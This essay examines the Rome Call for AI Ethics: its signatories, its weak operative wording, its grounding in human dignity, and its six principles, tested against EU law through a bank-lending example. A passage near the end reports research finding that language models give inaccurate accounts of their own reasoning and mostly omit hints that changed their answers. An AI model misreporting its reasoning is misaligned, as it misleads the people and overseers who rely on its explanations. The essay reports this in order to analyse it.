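# The text and six principles of the Rome Call for AI Ethics

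## What the Rome Call is and what its signatories agreed to

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short declaration on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian ministry of innovation signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020. The declaration starts from human dignity, the equal worth that every person has by being human. It then has three parts, on ethics, education and rights, followed by six principles for AI: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Signing is voluntary, and universities, other companies and leaders of the major religions have since signed.

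The Pontifical Academy for Life is a Vatican body that works on bioethics. Three days before the signing, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then its president, listed its traditional subjects as abortion, prenatal diagnosis, euthanasia, palliative care and stem cells (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly*, 2020). The Academy had come to AI gradually, taking up human life in a technological age in 2017 and the ethics of robots in 2019.

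At the same press conference, Paglia described the Rome Call as "not an official text of the Academy" but a document of shared commitments that the Academy had proposed. So it is not Church teaching, and a software company could sign it without accepting any doctrine. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, since the Vatican website lists the Rome Call among the Academy's own documents. It appears there only in English, while most of the other documents listed are available in several languages.

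### Who signed

The version on the Vatican's website, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), bears the date 28 February 2020 and no names at all. This is the signed text, and for the list of signatories one has to look elsewhere. A later brochure, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethic*, gives five people under the heading "The First Signatories":

- Vincenzo Paglia, for the Academy
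- Brad Smith, president of Microsoft
- John Kelly III, executive vice president of IBM
- Qu Dongyu, director-general of the FAO
- Paola Pisano, Italian minister of innovation

Some accounts name different signatories. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020), which *Fortune* published online on the day of the ceremony, includes David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, and omits Pisano. A Vatican News item from May 2020, which Catholic Focus reposted, also lists representatives of the European Parliament as signatories.

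The organisers' own records show, however, that Sassoli, the president of the European Parliament, spoke at the event but did not sign. Their press release of 28 February 2020, which the campaign's website reposted as the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), has the same five names as the brochure and mentions Sassoli separately as a participant in the ceremony. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories*, he attended and gave an address. Vatican News' *PAV marks first anniversary of “Rome Call AI” document* (2021) dropped the Parliament from the list, and the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) describes the five as signing "in the presence of" the Parliament's president. The distinction matters somewhat because his signature would have tied the declaration to an institution that was soon to legislate on AI.

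### The text in order

The signed text is about 1,630 words long. The Introduction has 465 words, Ethics 311, Education 379 and Rights 372. The remaining 100 or so words, roughly 6% of the text, contain the six principles, which are the best-known part of the Rome Call, and a closing line.

In its Introduction, the Rome Call describes the benefits of AI as real but "by no means guaranteed". It says that new technology must serve the whole "human family", a phrase from the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that everyone involved, from design to distribution and use, should accept responsibility for it. It also describes a future in which machines support people and nature and do not gradually replace them.

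The ethics section applies the equal dignity of all human beings to AI and bans discrimination and exploitation. The education section covers schooling, lifelong learning and access for people whom the digital transition might leave behind. The rights section covers regulation and proposes a "duty of explanation", an obligation to make an AI system's decision criteria, purpose and objectives understandable.

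The six principles come at the end of the Rights section, without a separate heading. A single sentence about what the sponsors of the Rome Call wish to promote introduces them. Later presentations separate the principles from this text. The brochure lists them in shortened form on their own page, and the campaign's web page, the RenAIssance Foundation's *The call*, describes the whole document as "3 impact areas and 6 principles".

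The campaign calls Ethics, Education and Rights "impact areas", but in the signed text they are only headings, and the phrase does not appear. Speakers also referred to the third heading as "law". Paglia told the press that the commitments belonged to three chapters, "ethics, law, and education". On the day of the signing he read out an address by Pope Francis, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (Francis, 2020), which also named "ethics, education and law". The difference may only be one of translation, since the Italian *diritto* can mean either law or a right. Both words fit the third part, which is as much about new regulation as about human rights.

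### Algor-ethics

The Rome Call uses the unusual term "algor-ethics", a blend of "algorithm" and "ethics". It appears twice in one paragraph of the signed text, with definitions that differ slightly. According to the text, developers should begin work on each algorithm with an "algor-ethical" vision, which it equates with ethics by design, the practice of applying ethical requirements from the start. A few lines later, it defines algor-ethics as "the ethical use of AI as defined by the following principles", which concerns how people use a system rather than how they build it. This second definition matters more because it gives algor-ethics no content beyond the six principles, so any vagueness in them carries over to the term.

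In the address, Francis used the word "algor-ethics" more broadly, for an emerging discipline, "the ethical development of algorithms", that aims at a competent and shared review of how people bring technology into human relationships. He also said it could help bring the principles of the Church's social teaching into digital technology, a religious role that the signed text does not mention. These principles are the dignity of the person, justice, solidarity, and subsidiarity (the idea that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them).

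A third account came from Paolo Benanti, a friar and member of the Academy who was one of the main proponents of the Rome Call. At the press conference, Benanti used "algorithm-ethics" almost literally, to mean a way of making judgments of good and bad computable, with ethical norms codified in a language that machines can use. That is a hard research programme, and the signed text doesn't commit anyone to it.

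Francis traced the term "algor-ethics" to a speech he gave on 14 November 2019 to a congress on the dignity of children in the digital world. He was discussing algorithms that find and remove illegal and harmful images online, and he appealed to computer engineers to take personal responsibility for the future they were building. In the Italian text, available in Nexa's *Udienza ai partecipanti al Convegno “Promoting Digital Child Dignity”* (2019), he speaks of them becoming promoters of a new field of ethics, "algor-etica". Three months later, the term's scope had widened from child protection to AI in general.

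### A desire to work together, or a commitment to comply

The operative sentence of the signed text is weak. The sponsors "express their desire to work together", nationally and internationally, to promote algor-ethics. On a strict reading, a company could satisfy this sentence by praising the six principles at conferences, whether or not its own products followed them.

The surrounding prose sounds far stricter, using "must" more than thirty times in those 1,630 words. But its subject is mostly AI systems, technology, education or access to it, and is "we" only four times. The third principle comes closest to obliging identifiable people, because it concerns those who design and deploy AI, but it is also on the list of things the sponsors would like to promote.

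On the campaign's website, the signatories instead "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, which is a commitment about their own conduct. Oddly, the same web page opens with a third formula, also found in the brochure's preface, which says the signatories "committed to request" the development of a certain kind of AI. This formula doesn't specify whom they are to request it from.

| Where the wording appears | What signatories do | With regard to what |
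|---|---|---|
| Signed text | "express their desire to work together" | promoting algor-ethics |
| Brochure preface and website | "committed to request" | AI that serves every person and humanity as a whole |
| Website, closing line | "commit to follow and comply" | the six principles |

Press material for later signings is closer to the strong reading. The Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024) describes signatories as committing to follow what the principles "dictate", and the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) describes them as committing to follow the principles. But these are the campaign's descriptions of the document, and the text that the five parties signed still contains the sentence about a desire to work together.

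Some evidence suggests that the promoters meant more than they wrote. Benanti told the press before the ceremony that IBM and Microsoft would be signing a call for ethical principles to be present in the AI products they "develop, sell and implement". Paglia expected partners willing to pay the costs that might result, and repeated in the press release that signing would have a cost for industry. Both men expressed this stronger understanding in February 2020, but the operative sentence does not include it.

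The campaign asks for something more definite from organisations that join now. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* requires them to make "concrete commitments" to apply the principles, and the campaign looks for organisations that have not acted incompatibly with the principles. The Canadian Council of Churches' *Rome Call for AI Ethics* shows how this works for one small signatory. The council's Faith and Life Sciences Reference Group applied, was accepted on 15 October 2024, and published its promises to continue theological reflection, teach the council's member churches about AI, and encourage partner organisations to sign. These are sensible promises for a church body, but they suggest that signatories largely write their own commitments, which in this case concern spreading the Rome Call more than any AI system.

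The preface to the brochure differs from the signed text in substance as well as force. Under the preface, signatories are to request AI whose "sole goal" is neither higher profit nor gradually taking over workers' jobs. The signed text doesn't mention profit. The closest line, in its Introduction, is about supporting human beings and not gradually replacing them, and doesn't specifically mention jobs. The preface's sentence is more pointed, but the word "sole" weakens it considerably, because a company could seek profit and one other goal and still meet its terms.

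### What the document lacks as an instrument

Gaps in the signed text would make it hard to hold a signatory to it. The document opens with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks but never defines it, so it is unclear which systems the principles cover. The text does not set out duties for each signatory, although a UN food agency, a government ministry and two technology companies could hardly be expected to have the same ones. Signatories do not have to report on their actions. The text does not assign anyone to monitor them, and it includes no sanction for a breach, not even removal from the list.

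The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), which covers October 2022 to October 2023, describes events and new signatures, such as a summit at the University of Notre Dame where eight universities signed. It does not review whether earlier signatories were keeping to the principles. Kahn had predicted on the day the Rome Call was first signed that critics would fault its lack of enforcement.

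This is normal for a declaration of principles. Paglia called the signing a starting point, and the Introduction presents the document as a search for "a language and solutions we can share". Such a text can serve its purpose without anyone checking whether signatories follow it, but the verb "comply" is a problem because it implies that someone does.

### Later versions and present caretakers

The brochure reprints the signed text in full and adds the names, the preface and a one-line version of each principle. A catalogue entry dates the RenAIssance Foundation and Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* to 2022. The website carries the short version too, but calls one principle "Accountability" where the brochure has "Responsibility". The Hiroshima Addendum of July 2024 restates the six principles for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. The Holy See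 Press Office (2024) reported that Benanti presented it in Hiroshima on 9 July.

The addendum's status is not entirely clear. The Holy See Press Office announced beforehand that it would become "an integral part" of the Rome Call. But the signed text has no amendment procedure, and the organisations that joined before July 2024 signed a document that did not include the addendum.

The RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit, looks after all this. Francis set it up on 12 April 2021, at Paglia's proposal, as an arm of the Academy. Renzo Pegoraro, a bioethicist with a medical degree, succeeded Paglia as president of the Academy at the end of May 2025, according to Catholic News Service's *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*. By October 2025 he was also president of the foundation. Pope Leo XIV signed new statutes for the Academy in February 2026, but Aleteia (2026)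 judged the changes marginal.

The wording has not changed through the handover. On 5 December 2026, the RenAIssance Foundation's home page had no announcement of a revised text. Its latest news was from 16 November, when the Academy signed a cooperation agreement on AI ethics with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace.

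## Human dignity and the commitments on ethics, education and rights

The Rome Call argues from human dignity in only a few lines, most of them at the start of the Ethics section. The argument begins with the claim that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. AI can threaten this equality. Algorithms may discriminate, people may use AI to exploit others, and "algorithmic conditioning" may narrow people's freedom. The Pontifical Academy for Life's signed text does not explain that last phrase. Those who make and use AI must therefore protect freedom and dignity, and AI systems must "serve and protect human beings and the environment in which they live".

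The conclusion that AI must serve humanity is stronger than the premises support. If AI threatens people's equal standing, it follows only that nobody should build or use it in ways that damage that standing. A chess program does no such damage, but it also does little to serve humanity, so it would seem to fall short of the requirement as worded. The conclusion needs the further premise that technology exists for people's good. The Rome Call asserts this premise in its Introduction but never argues for it, though most readers will probably accept it.

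### The Universal Declaration as common ground

The argument about people draws entirely on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The phrase "human family" comes from its Preamble, the claim about freedom and equality from Article 1, and the list of grounds on which algorithms must not discriminate from Article 2. The signed text does not mention God or name any Church teaching. On the campaign's website, the RenAIssance Foundation sums up the Ethics impact area with the first sentence of Article 1.

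The signed text of the Rome Call doesn't quote the Universal Declaration exactly. Article 1 of the Declaration asks people to act towards one another in a spirit of "brotherhood", which the signed text changes to "fellowship", probably to avoid a male word. Less visibly, the signed text turns Article 2, which entitles everyone to the Declaration's rights without distinction, into a rule about how algorithms treat people. The list of protected grounds dates from 1948 and doesn't include age or disability. Old and disabled people therefore have to rely on its closing words, "or other status", which is awkward because the Rome Call is so concerned with both groups.

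In his speech on the day of the signing, *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*, Paglia (2020) compared the moment with the years after the Second World War, when people who had lived through totalitarianism produced the Universal Declaration. He argued that this time people should act before the devastation. Drawing on the Declaration also had a practical advantage, since a software company, a ministry and a UN agency could all accept a UN document. Francis made a similar point in his address that day, describing human rights as "an important point of convergence" between different visions of the world.

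Representatives of the three Abrahamic religions signed the Rome Call in January 2023. Pope Francis told participants that it was "not acceptable" to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm, according to *The life and future of a human being must not be left* (2023) in the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano. The signed text has no such rule. It says people should be able to understand the logic behind an algorithm's decisions, but does not settle whether an algorithm should make them.

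### The Catholic grounds

In his 2020 address, Francis cited four principles of Catholic social teaching as grounds for the same commitments. The signed text names only two of them. It bases its argument on dignity and mentions solidarity once, in a sentence on access to education.

The signed text omits subsidiarity, which makes some difference to whose views are represented. Francis argued that it is not enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers, and he wanted "intermediate social bodies" that could express the ethical views of users and educators. The signed text calls for a consensus among politicians, UN agencies and other intergovernmental organisations, researchers, academics and non-governmental organisations. Ordinary users are included only so far as one of these groups represents them.

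The signed text does use one phrase that sounds Catholic. It twice calls the Earth our "common and shared home", the second time in quotation marks but without a source. "Our common home" appears in the subtitle of *Laudato si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. The Universal Declaration contains nothing about the environment, so the Rome Call's concern for it needs some other support, which the signed text doesn't supply. One sentence in the Introduction asks for respect for "the inherent dignity of each of its members and all natural environments". This is probably loose grammar, though read literally it could give dignity to natural environments too.

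Later Church documents develop the religious account. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, says that a person's worth rests on being created in the image of God, not on skills, cognitive achievements or success. It remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering. The note warns that if people treat human and artificial intelligence as nearly the same, they may start to value each other by the work they can perform.

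Any of the Rome Call's signatories could accept that worth doesn't depend on ability, but some might not accept the theological ground or the example of the unborn child. The signed text quotes Article 1, under which human beings are "born" free and equal, and so avoids a dispute over the unborn, on which the Academy has firm views and Microsoft presumably has none.

*Antiqua et Nova* does not mention the Rome Call, but it cites Francis's address at the signing four times. The full notes published by the Holy See Press Office (2025) show that the document's line about human rights as common ground comes from that address. Another note quotes a 2023 speech in which Francis listed inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability, which is almost the Rome Call's list, without responsibility. So the ideas reached official teaching through the pope's speeches rather than through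 the declaration.

*Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, came out in May 2026 and carries more authority than a departmental note. Leo warns that AI could diminish human dignity and the value of work, which he regards as part of how people find purpose and fulfilment. Work is much less prominent in the signed text of the Rome Call, which mentions it mainly as one of the areas AI is changing and in an example about remote working.

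### Is dignity too vague to decide anything?

In *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003), the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either slogans or vague restatements of more precise ideas, mainly respect for persons and their autonomy. Rules on consent, confidentiality and discrimination already protect patients, and in her view the word "dignity" adds nothing to them. She suggested that religious writing, especially Catholic writing, might partly explain the word's popularity.

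Her objection fits the Rome Call fairly well. Without the word "dignity", the clause on discrimination would forbid the same conduct. The later brochure from the Pontifical Academy for Life makes the role of dignity slightly clearer by giving it as the reason not to discriminate: "because every human being has equal dignity". But knowing the reason for the rule doesn't help much in deciding hard cases.

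The philosopher Suzy Killmister replied in *Dignity: not such a useless concept* (2010) that dignity is the capacity to live by one's own standards and principles. This gives the word some content. A hospital might have a patient's consent to an examination and still violate her dignity by ignoring her standards of modesty. But people can lose capacities, and the Rome Call needs a dignity that everyone has equally, so Killmister defends a somewhat different concept.

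The difference matters when, for example, a care home gives a robotic pet to a woman with dementia, who believes it is alive. She strokes it and talks to it, and she is calmer in the evenings. After a few months the home cuts back its evening staff.

The signed text partly supports using the robot. It says AI must help people develop their abilities, and its Education section recommends technology to help people with cognitive disabilities take part in social life. But it also says AI must never exploit people, "especially those who are most vulnerable", and the home is now saving money because of a false belief that the woman can't correct. Whether this is exploitation depends on the meaning of the word, which the signed text doesn't define. The text separately requires that each person know when they are dealing with a machine, a condition the woman cannot reliably meet, however often the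 staff remind her.

Macklin would ask whether the woman's representative agreed and whether the robot harms her. Killmister would consider the standards she lived by, such as whether she hated being fooled. The Vatican's 2025 note gives the most direct answer. It approves of AI that helps people form genuine connections with each other but objects when AI replaces the relationship between patients and those who care for them, so by its standard the robot was acceptable until the evening staff left.

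This answer relies on an account of why human company matters, and the signed text doesn't contain one. Equal dignity alone establishes that the woman's interests count as much as anyone else's, even if she will remember nothing tomorrow, so "useless" seems too strong. But the care home can't work out from that principle what her interests are.

### Ethics: three requirements and a ban

The Ethics section sets three requirements for technological advancement to count as true progress. It must include every human being and discriminate against no one. It must have at heart "the good of humankind and the good of every human being". And it must care for the planet with a "highly sustainable approach" that includes using AI for sustainable food systems. The mention of food systems presumably reflects the FAO's interests.

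The second requirement is the most demanding, because the good of humankind and the good of every human being can conflict. A system that detects benefit fraud may save public money that helps millions, but also wrongly accuse a few hundred people. If technology must serve the good of every person, the harm to those few hundred could be enough to rule the system out. But the phrase "every human being" adds little protection if the good of humankind can outweigh theirs. The signed text gives no rule for choosing between these readings. It also applies the requirements to technological advancement in general, so it would be hard to show that any particular product had failed them.

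None of the six principles mentions the environment, although the Pontifical Academy for Life's signed text includes an environmental requirement and uses the word "planet" six times, and related phrases several times more. Since the operative sentence defines algor-ethics by those principles, a signatory could promote all of algor-ethics without considering a data centre's electricity supply. The signed text also doesn't mention the resources that AI consumes. The Vatican was more direct in 2025, when its note described the "vast amounts of energy and water" that AI models and their hardware use.

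The ban on exploitation can be compared with Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This prohibition applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that breach it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

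The Rome Call's ban is far broader than Article 5's, since it covers exploitation "in any way" and of anyone. Software that sets a punishing pace for low-paid warehouse staff could plausibly breach it, but Article 5 would probably not apply unless the software also distorted their behaviour in the required sense. The robotic pet would probably be lawful under Article 5 too, unless it began persuading its owner to hand over her savings. The Rome Call's breadth makes its ban harder to apply, because the document offers no way to settle disagreements about whether a practice is exploitative.

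### Education: many duties and nobody to carry them out

The Education section calls for universal access to education, teaching methods accessible to all, and curricula that span the humanities, science and technology. It says older people should have lifelong learning and access to offline services "during the digital and technological transition", which leaves it unclear whether they should keep those services afterwards. It also says AI should help disabled people learn and become more independent.

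In its most distinctive passage, the Rome Call says schools need high, objective standards that go beyond digital skills to whether each person can fully express their capabilities and will work for the good of the community, "even when there is no personal benefit". Francis made nearly the same point in his address, calling for solid reasons to keep pursuing the common good when it brings no immediate advantage. He added that training people to use new technologies correctly would not be enough, because the technologies are not neutral and shape people's values. It is hard to see how a school could objectively test willingness to work without personal benefit, and the Rome Call doesn't suggest a way.

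It also doesn't say who should deliver or pay for any of this. None of the five original signatories writes school curricula.

More recent work on AI literacy is narrower and easier to use. In May 2025, the European Commission and the OECD published a draft framework for primary and secondary schools, with 22 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and designing AI. A teacher could plan a term around it. It offers much less to the older people and adults with disabilities whom the Rome Call included. Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In November 2025, the Commission proposed lightening that duty.

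The Education section is also dated. It predates chatbots that could do students' homework, and it treats AI in the classroom mostly as an aid to inclusion. The Vatican's note raises concerns about systems that "merely provide answers" that students should work out for themselves, and about the effect on the relationship between teacher and student. The Rome Call mentions neither concern.

### Rights: regulation and facial recognition

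The Rights section calls for regulations and principles that protect people, "particularly the weak and the underprivileged", and natural environments. It also proposes the duty of explanation. Its support for law is slightly qualified, as it describes values, principles "and in some cases, legal regulations" as indispensable. The wording is stronger for technologies with a higher risk of affecting human rights, for which "new forms of regulation must be encouraged", and facial recognition is the only example given.

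IBM and Microsoft had both worked on facial recognition, so it was notable that they signed a document with this clause. The clause calls for regulation that would promote transparency and compliance with ethical principles, but not for a ban or for limits on who may use the technology.

IBM and Microsoft both went further within four months. On 8 June 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of the US Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Three days later Brad Smith, who had signed the Rome Call for Microsoft, announced that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law, grounded in human rights, to govern it.

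Neither announcement cited the Rome Call. Krishna's letter appealed to IBM's own principles of trust and transparency. The murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May, and the protests that followed, were a more obvious cause than the Rome Call. Smith's demand for legislation matches the Rome Call's, but he had been asking for laws on facial recognition since 2018. When the signatories marked the first anniversary, the FAO quoted an IBM representative, Gil, who was proud of the company's signature and listed its governance framework, risk assessments and open-source toolkits as its work on AI ethics. This list describes the company's existing programme and doesn't show what the signature changed.

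The EU now has the kind of regulation the clause asked for, and some of it is stricter. Article 5 of the AI Act bans the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. It also bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Police generally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. The Act classes most other remote biometric identification as high-risk, which requires measures such as risk management and human oversight. These rules do not cover using a face to unlock a phone.

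### Ethics by design

Paglia argued for ethics by design in his speech at the signing. He wanted ethics to accompany the whole production cycle, starting with the choice of projects to invest in. If ethics comes in only when a product is "built and in the box", he said, "recourse to ethical principles is almost useless". At that stage, people can only try to regulate the product's use, and the end user has to decide how to apply it using abstract ideas about rights and dignity.

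Paglia's version begins with the investment in an algorithm, when people can still decide not to build it. The signed text begins later, with the algorithm's development. Paglia's version also differs from Benanti's technical programme of making ethical judgments computable. Paglia was mostly describing an organisational task, in which people with different skills share responsibility at each stage of research, design, production and distribution.

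Paglia's claim that ethics fails when it comes late is clearly partly right. A company that trains a hiring system on biased records will find it expensive to repair later, and a customer may not be able to repair it at all. But Paglia cited only "experience" as evidence and gave no example, and there is evidence against him. That June, IBM and Microsoft restricted or stopped selling facial recognition products they had already built, and both gave ethical reasons.

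Considering ethics during design also has limits, because designers can't foresee every use of a system. The Vatican conceded in its 2025 note that the effects of AI "may not always be predictable from their inception", and it called for responses at all levels of society as those effects become clearer. The maker of the robotic pet could leave out any feature that sells things to confused people, and could consult carers and patients before building it, but could not stop the care home from sending the evening staff home.

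## The six principles one by one

The six principles exist in three wordings: the signed text from the Pontifical Academy for Life, the short version, and the restatement for generative AI in Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*.

| Principle | Signed text | Short version | Hiroshima Addendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "in principle, AI systems must be explainable" | "AI systems must be understandable to all" | Machine-made content must be "immediately recognizable to each user" |
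| Inclusion | Consider everyone's needs, so that all can benefit and have the best possible conditions to develop | Do not discriminate against anyone, because all have equal dignity | Include and respect different cultures, traditions and languages |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI "must proceed with responsibility and transparency" | Someone must always take responsibility "for what a machine does" | Create standards to certify the source of digital content, and a way to trace its history |
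| Impartiality | "do not create or act according to bias" | "AI systems must not follow or create biases" | Generated content must not perpetuate or amplify existing biases |
| Reliability | AI systems "must be able to work reliably" | "AI must be reliable" | Pay "special attention" to reliability and robustness |
| Security and privacy | Work securely and respect "the privacy of users" | The same, in slightly different words | Ensuring users' security and privacy is "crucial" |

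A lending decision is a good test of these wordings. Suppose a developer sells a bank a model that predicts which applicants will fail to repay. A woman applies for a loan, the model gives her a high risk score, and a loan officer sends her a refusal.

### Transparency

In the signed text, "in principle" could mean that explainability is a firm principle, or only that an explanation must be possible in theory, even if nobody ever produces one. The short version drops the phrase and adds an audience, "all". A model that a specialist could work out in a month would meet the weaker reading of the signed text but not the short version, since "all" includes applicants who struggle with percentages.

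Across its versions, the Rome Call contains four different duties under the heading of transparency:

- **An explainable system.** This is the principle in the signed text. It concerns the model itself, and the bank could meet it without explaining anything to anyone.
- **The logic given to the individual.** This is the duty of explanation, under which the woman could learn how the model arrived at her score.
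- **Knowing that one is dealing with a machine.** The Ethics section requires this. It covers the bank's chatbot and, less clearly, a scoring model that the woman never sees.
- **Recognisable AI-made content.** The Addendum requires this. It would cover the refusal letter if a language model wrote it.

Like the environmental requirement, the duty of explanation and the duty to disclose that a person is dealing with a machine appear only in the prose of the signed text, so a signatory could promote all of algor-ethics and leave both out. The text is also tentative about the duty of explanation, describing "some form" of it as "essential to consider". But the explanation it describes is ambitious, covering a system's purpose and objectives as well as its criteria. Knowing the purpose could matter to the woman. If the developer had built the model to predict profit, the bank might be refusing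 her because she would repay early and pay little interest.

On the day of the signing, Kahn pointed out that the text does not specify whether a system must be explainable to its creators, its users or the people its output affects. He added that some of the most effective algorithms are very hard to interpret, so some prominent researchers worried that requiring explainability would limit or delay useful applications in areas such as medicine.

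The duty of explanation partly answers the objection about audience, since it refers to "individuals", presumably those the decision affects. The objection about lost accuracy seems weaker for lending than for medicine. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured variables, such as income and missed payments. A bank may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing a model it can explain, while a hospital that uses AI to read scans may lose more.

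### What a European bank already has to explain

The EU had already had a version of a duty of explanation for almost two years when the signatories proposed to consider one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

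This rule probably covers the woman's refusal, despite the loan officer's signature, if the officer routinely follows the score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score from another company is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual profiling had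 treated her as unable to afford the €10.

The Court of Justice of the EU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form that would let her contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, the loan applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

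This standard is more useful than either wording of the transparency principle. Publishing the formula would make the bank's model explainable, at least to experts, but would not satisfy the Court. Making the model "understandable to all" would go further than necessary, because the woman only needs to understand the bank's refusal well enough to challenge it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions people make with an AI system's help. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk, so if a bank bases a decision on the output of one, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

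It is unclear whether she could use this right today. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. But the postponed rules include the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, so the bank could reasonably argue that she must wait.

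Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers disclosure, has also applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement did not change its substance, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), although developers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Developers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's guidelines apply this duty to robotic companion pets but not to recommender systems, which involve no conversational or responsive exchange.

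By the same reasoning, Article 50 would cover the bank's chatbot but not its scoring model, which affects the woman far more. The Rome Call's phrase "interacting with a machine" has the same weakness. The GDPR partly fills the gap by requiring companies to tell people when they use automated decision-making.

The Addendum is stricter than the law on generated content. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists two things that organisations using AI must visibly label: deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. A letter refusing a loan is neither. Developers must also put machine-readable marks in generated content, but the woman would not see those when she opened the letter, so it would not be "immediately recognizable" to her as AI-generated.

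### How far a model can be explained

A conventional lending model might use twenty inputs, and a bank can work out how much each one contributed to a score. This is much harder if the bank uses a large language model to read applications, because nobody wrote the rules the model follows.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal steps behind one model's answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one case, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

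The reasoning that models write out before answering has a similar problem. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to test questions. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced both, and their figures may differ.

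A bank therefore shouldn't treat a language model's account of its own recommendation as an explanation. The account may be fluent but wrong, and the Court requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. The bank could still claim that its model was explainable "in principle".

### Inclusion and impartiality

Under the signed text's principle of inclusion, everyone's needs count, everyone should be able to benefit, and all individuals should have "the best possible conditions" to develop. A bank would find this hard to meet. A model trained on credit histories will tend to reject people who have never borrowed, such as young adults and recent migrants, and the signed text would seem to require some other way of assessing them.

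The short version requires only that systems not discriminate. A bank that refused everyone without a credit history could claim to comply. This wording overlaps so heavily with impartiality that the short version arguably has only five distinct principles. The Addendum gives inclusion separate content again, though of a different kind. For example, a chatbot that served customers well in German but badly in Turkish would fall short of it.

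The signed text phrases impartiality as an instruction ("do not create or act according to bias") but doesn't specify who it is for. More seriously, no version defines bias. Suppose the bank's model assesses two groups of 1,000 applicants, and more people in Group A than in Group B will fail to repay their loans.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters the bank refuses | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
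| All refusals | 500 | 200 |
| Refusals that are right | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Good payers | 500 | 800 |
| Good payers the bank refuses | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |

The bank can fairly point out that the model catches the same share of defaulters in both groups, and that a refusal is equally likely to be right in both. But applicants who would have repaid are four times as likely to be refused if they are in Group A.

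The share of good payers whom the bank refuses is the product of three numbers: the ratio of defaulters to good payers, the ratio of wrong refusals to right ones, and the share of defaulters caught. For Group A that is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For Group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The last two numbers are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the groups' different default rates, not from an error in the model.

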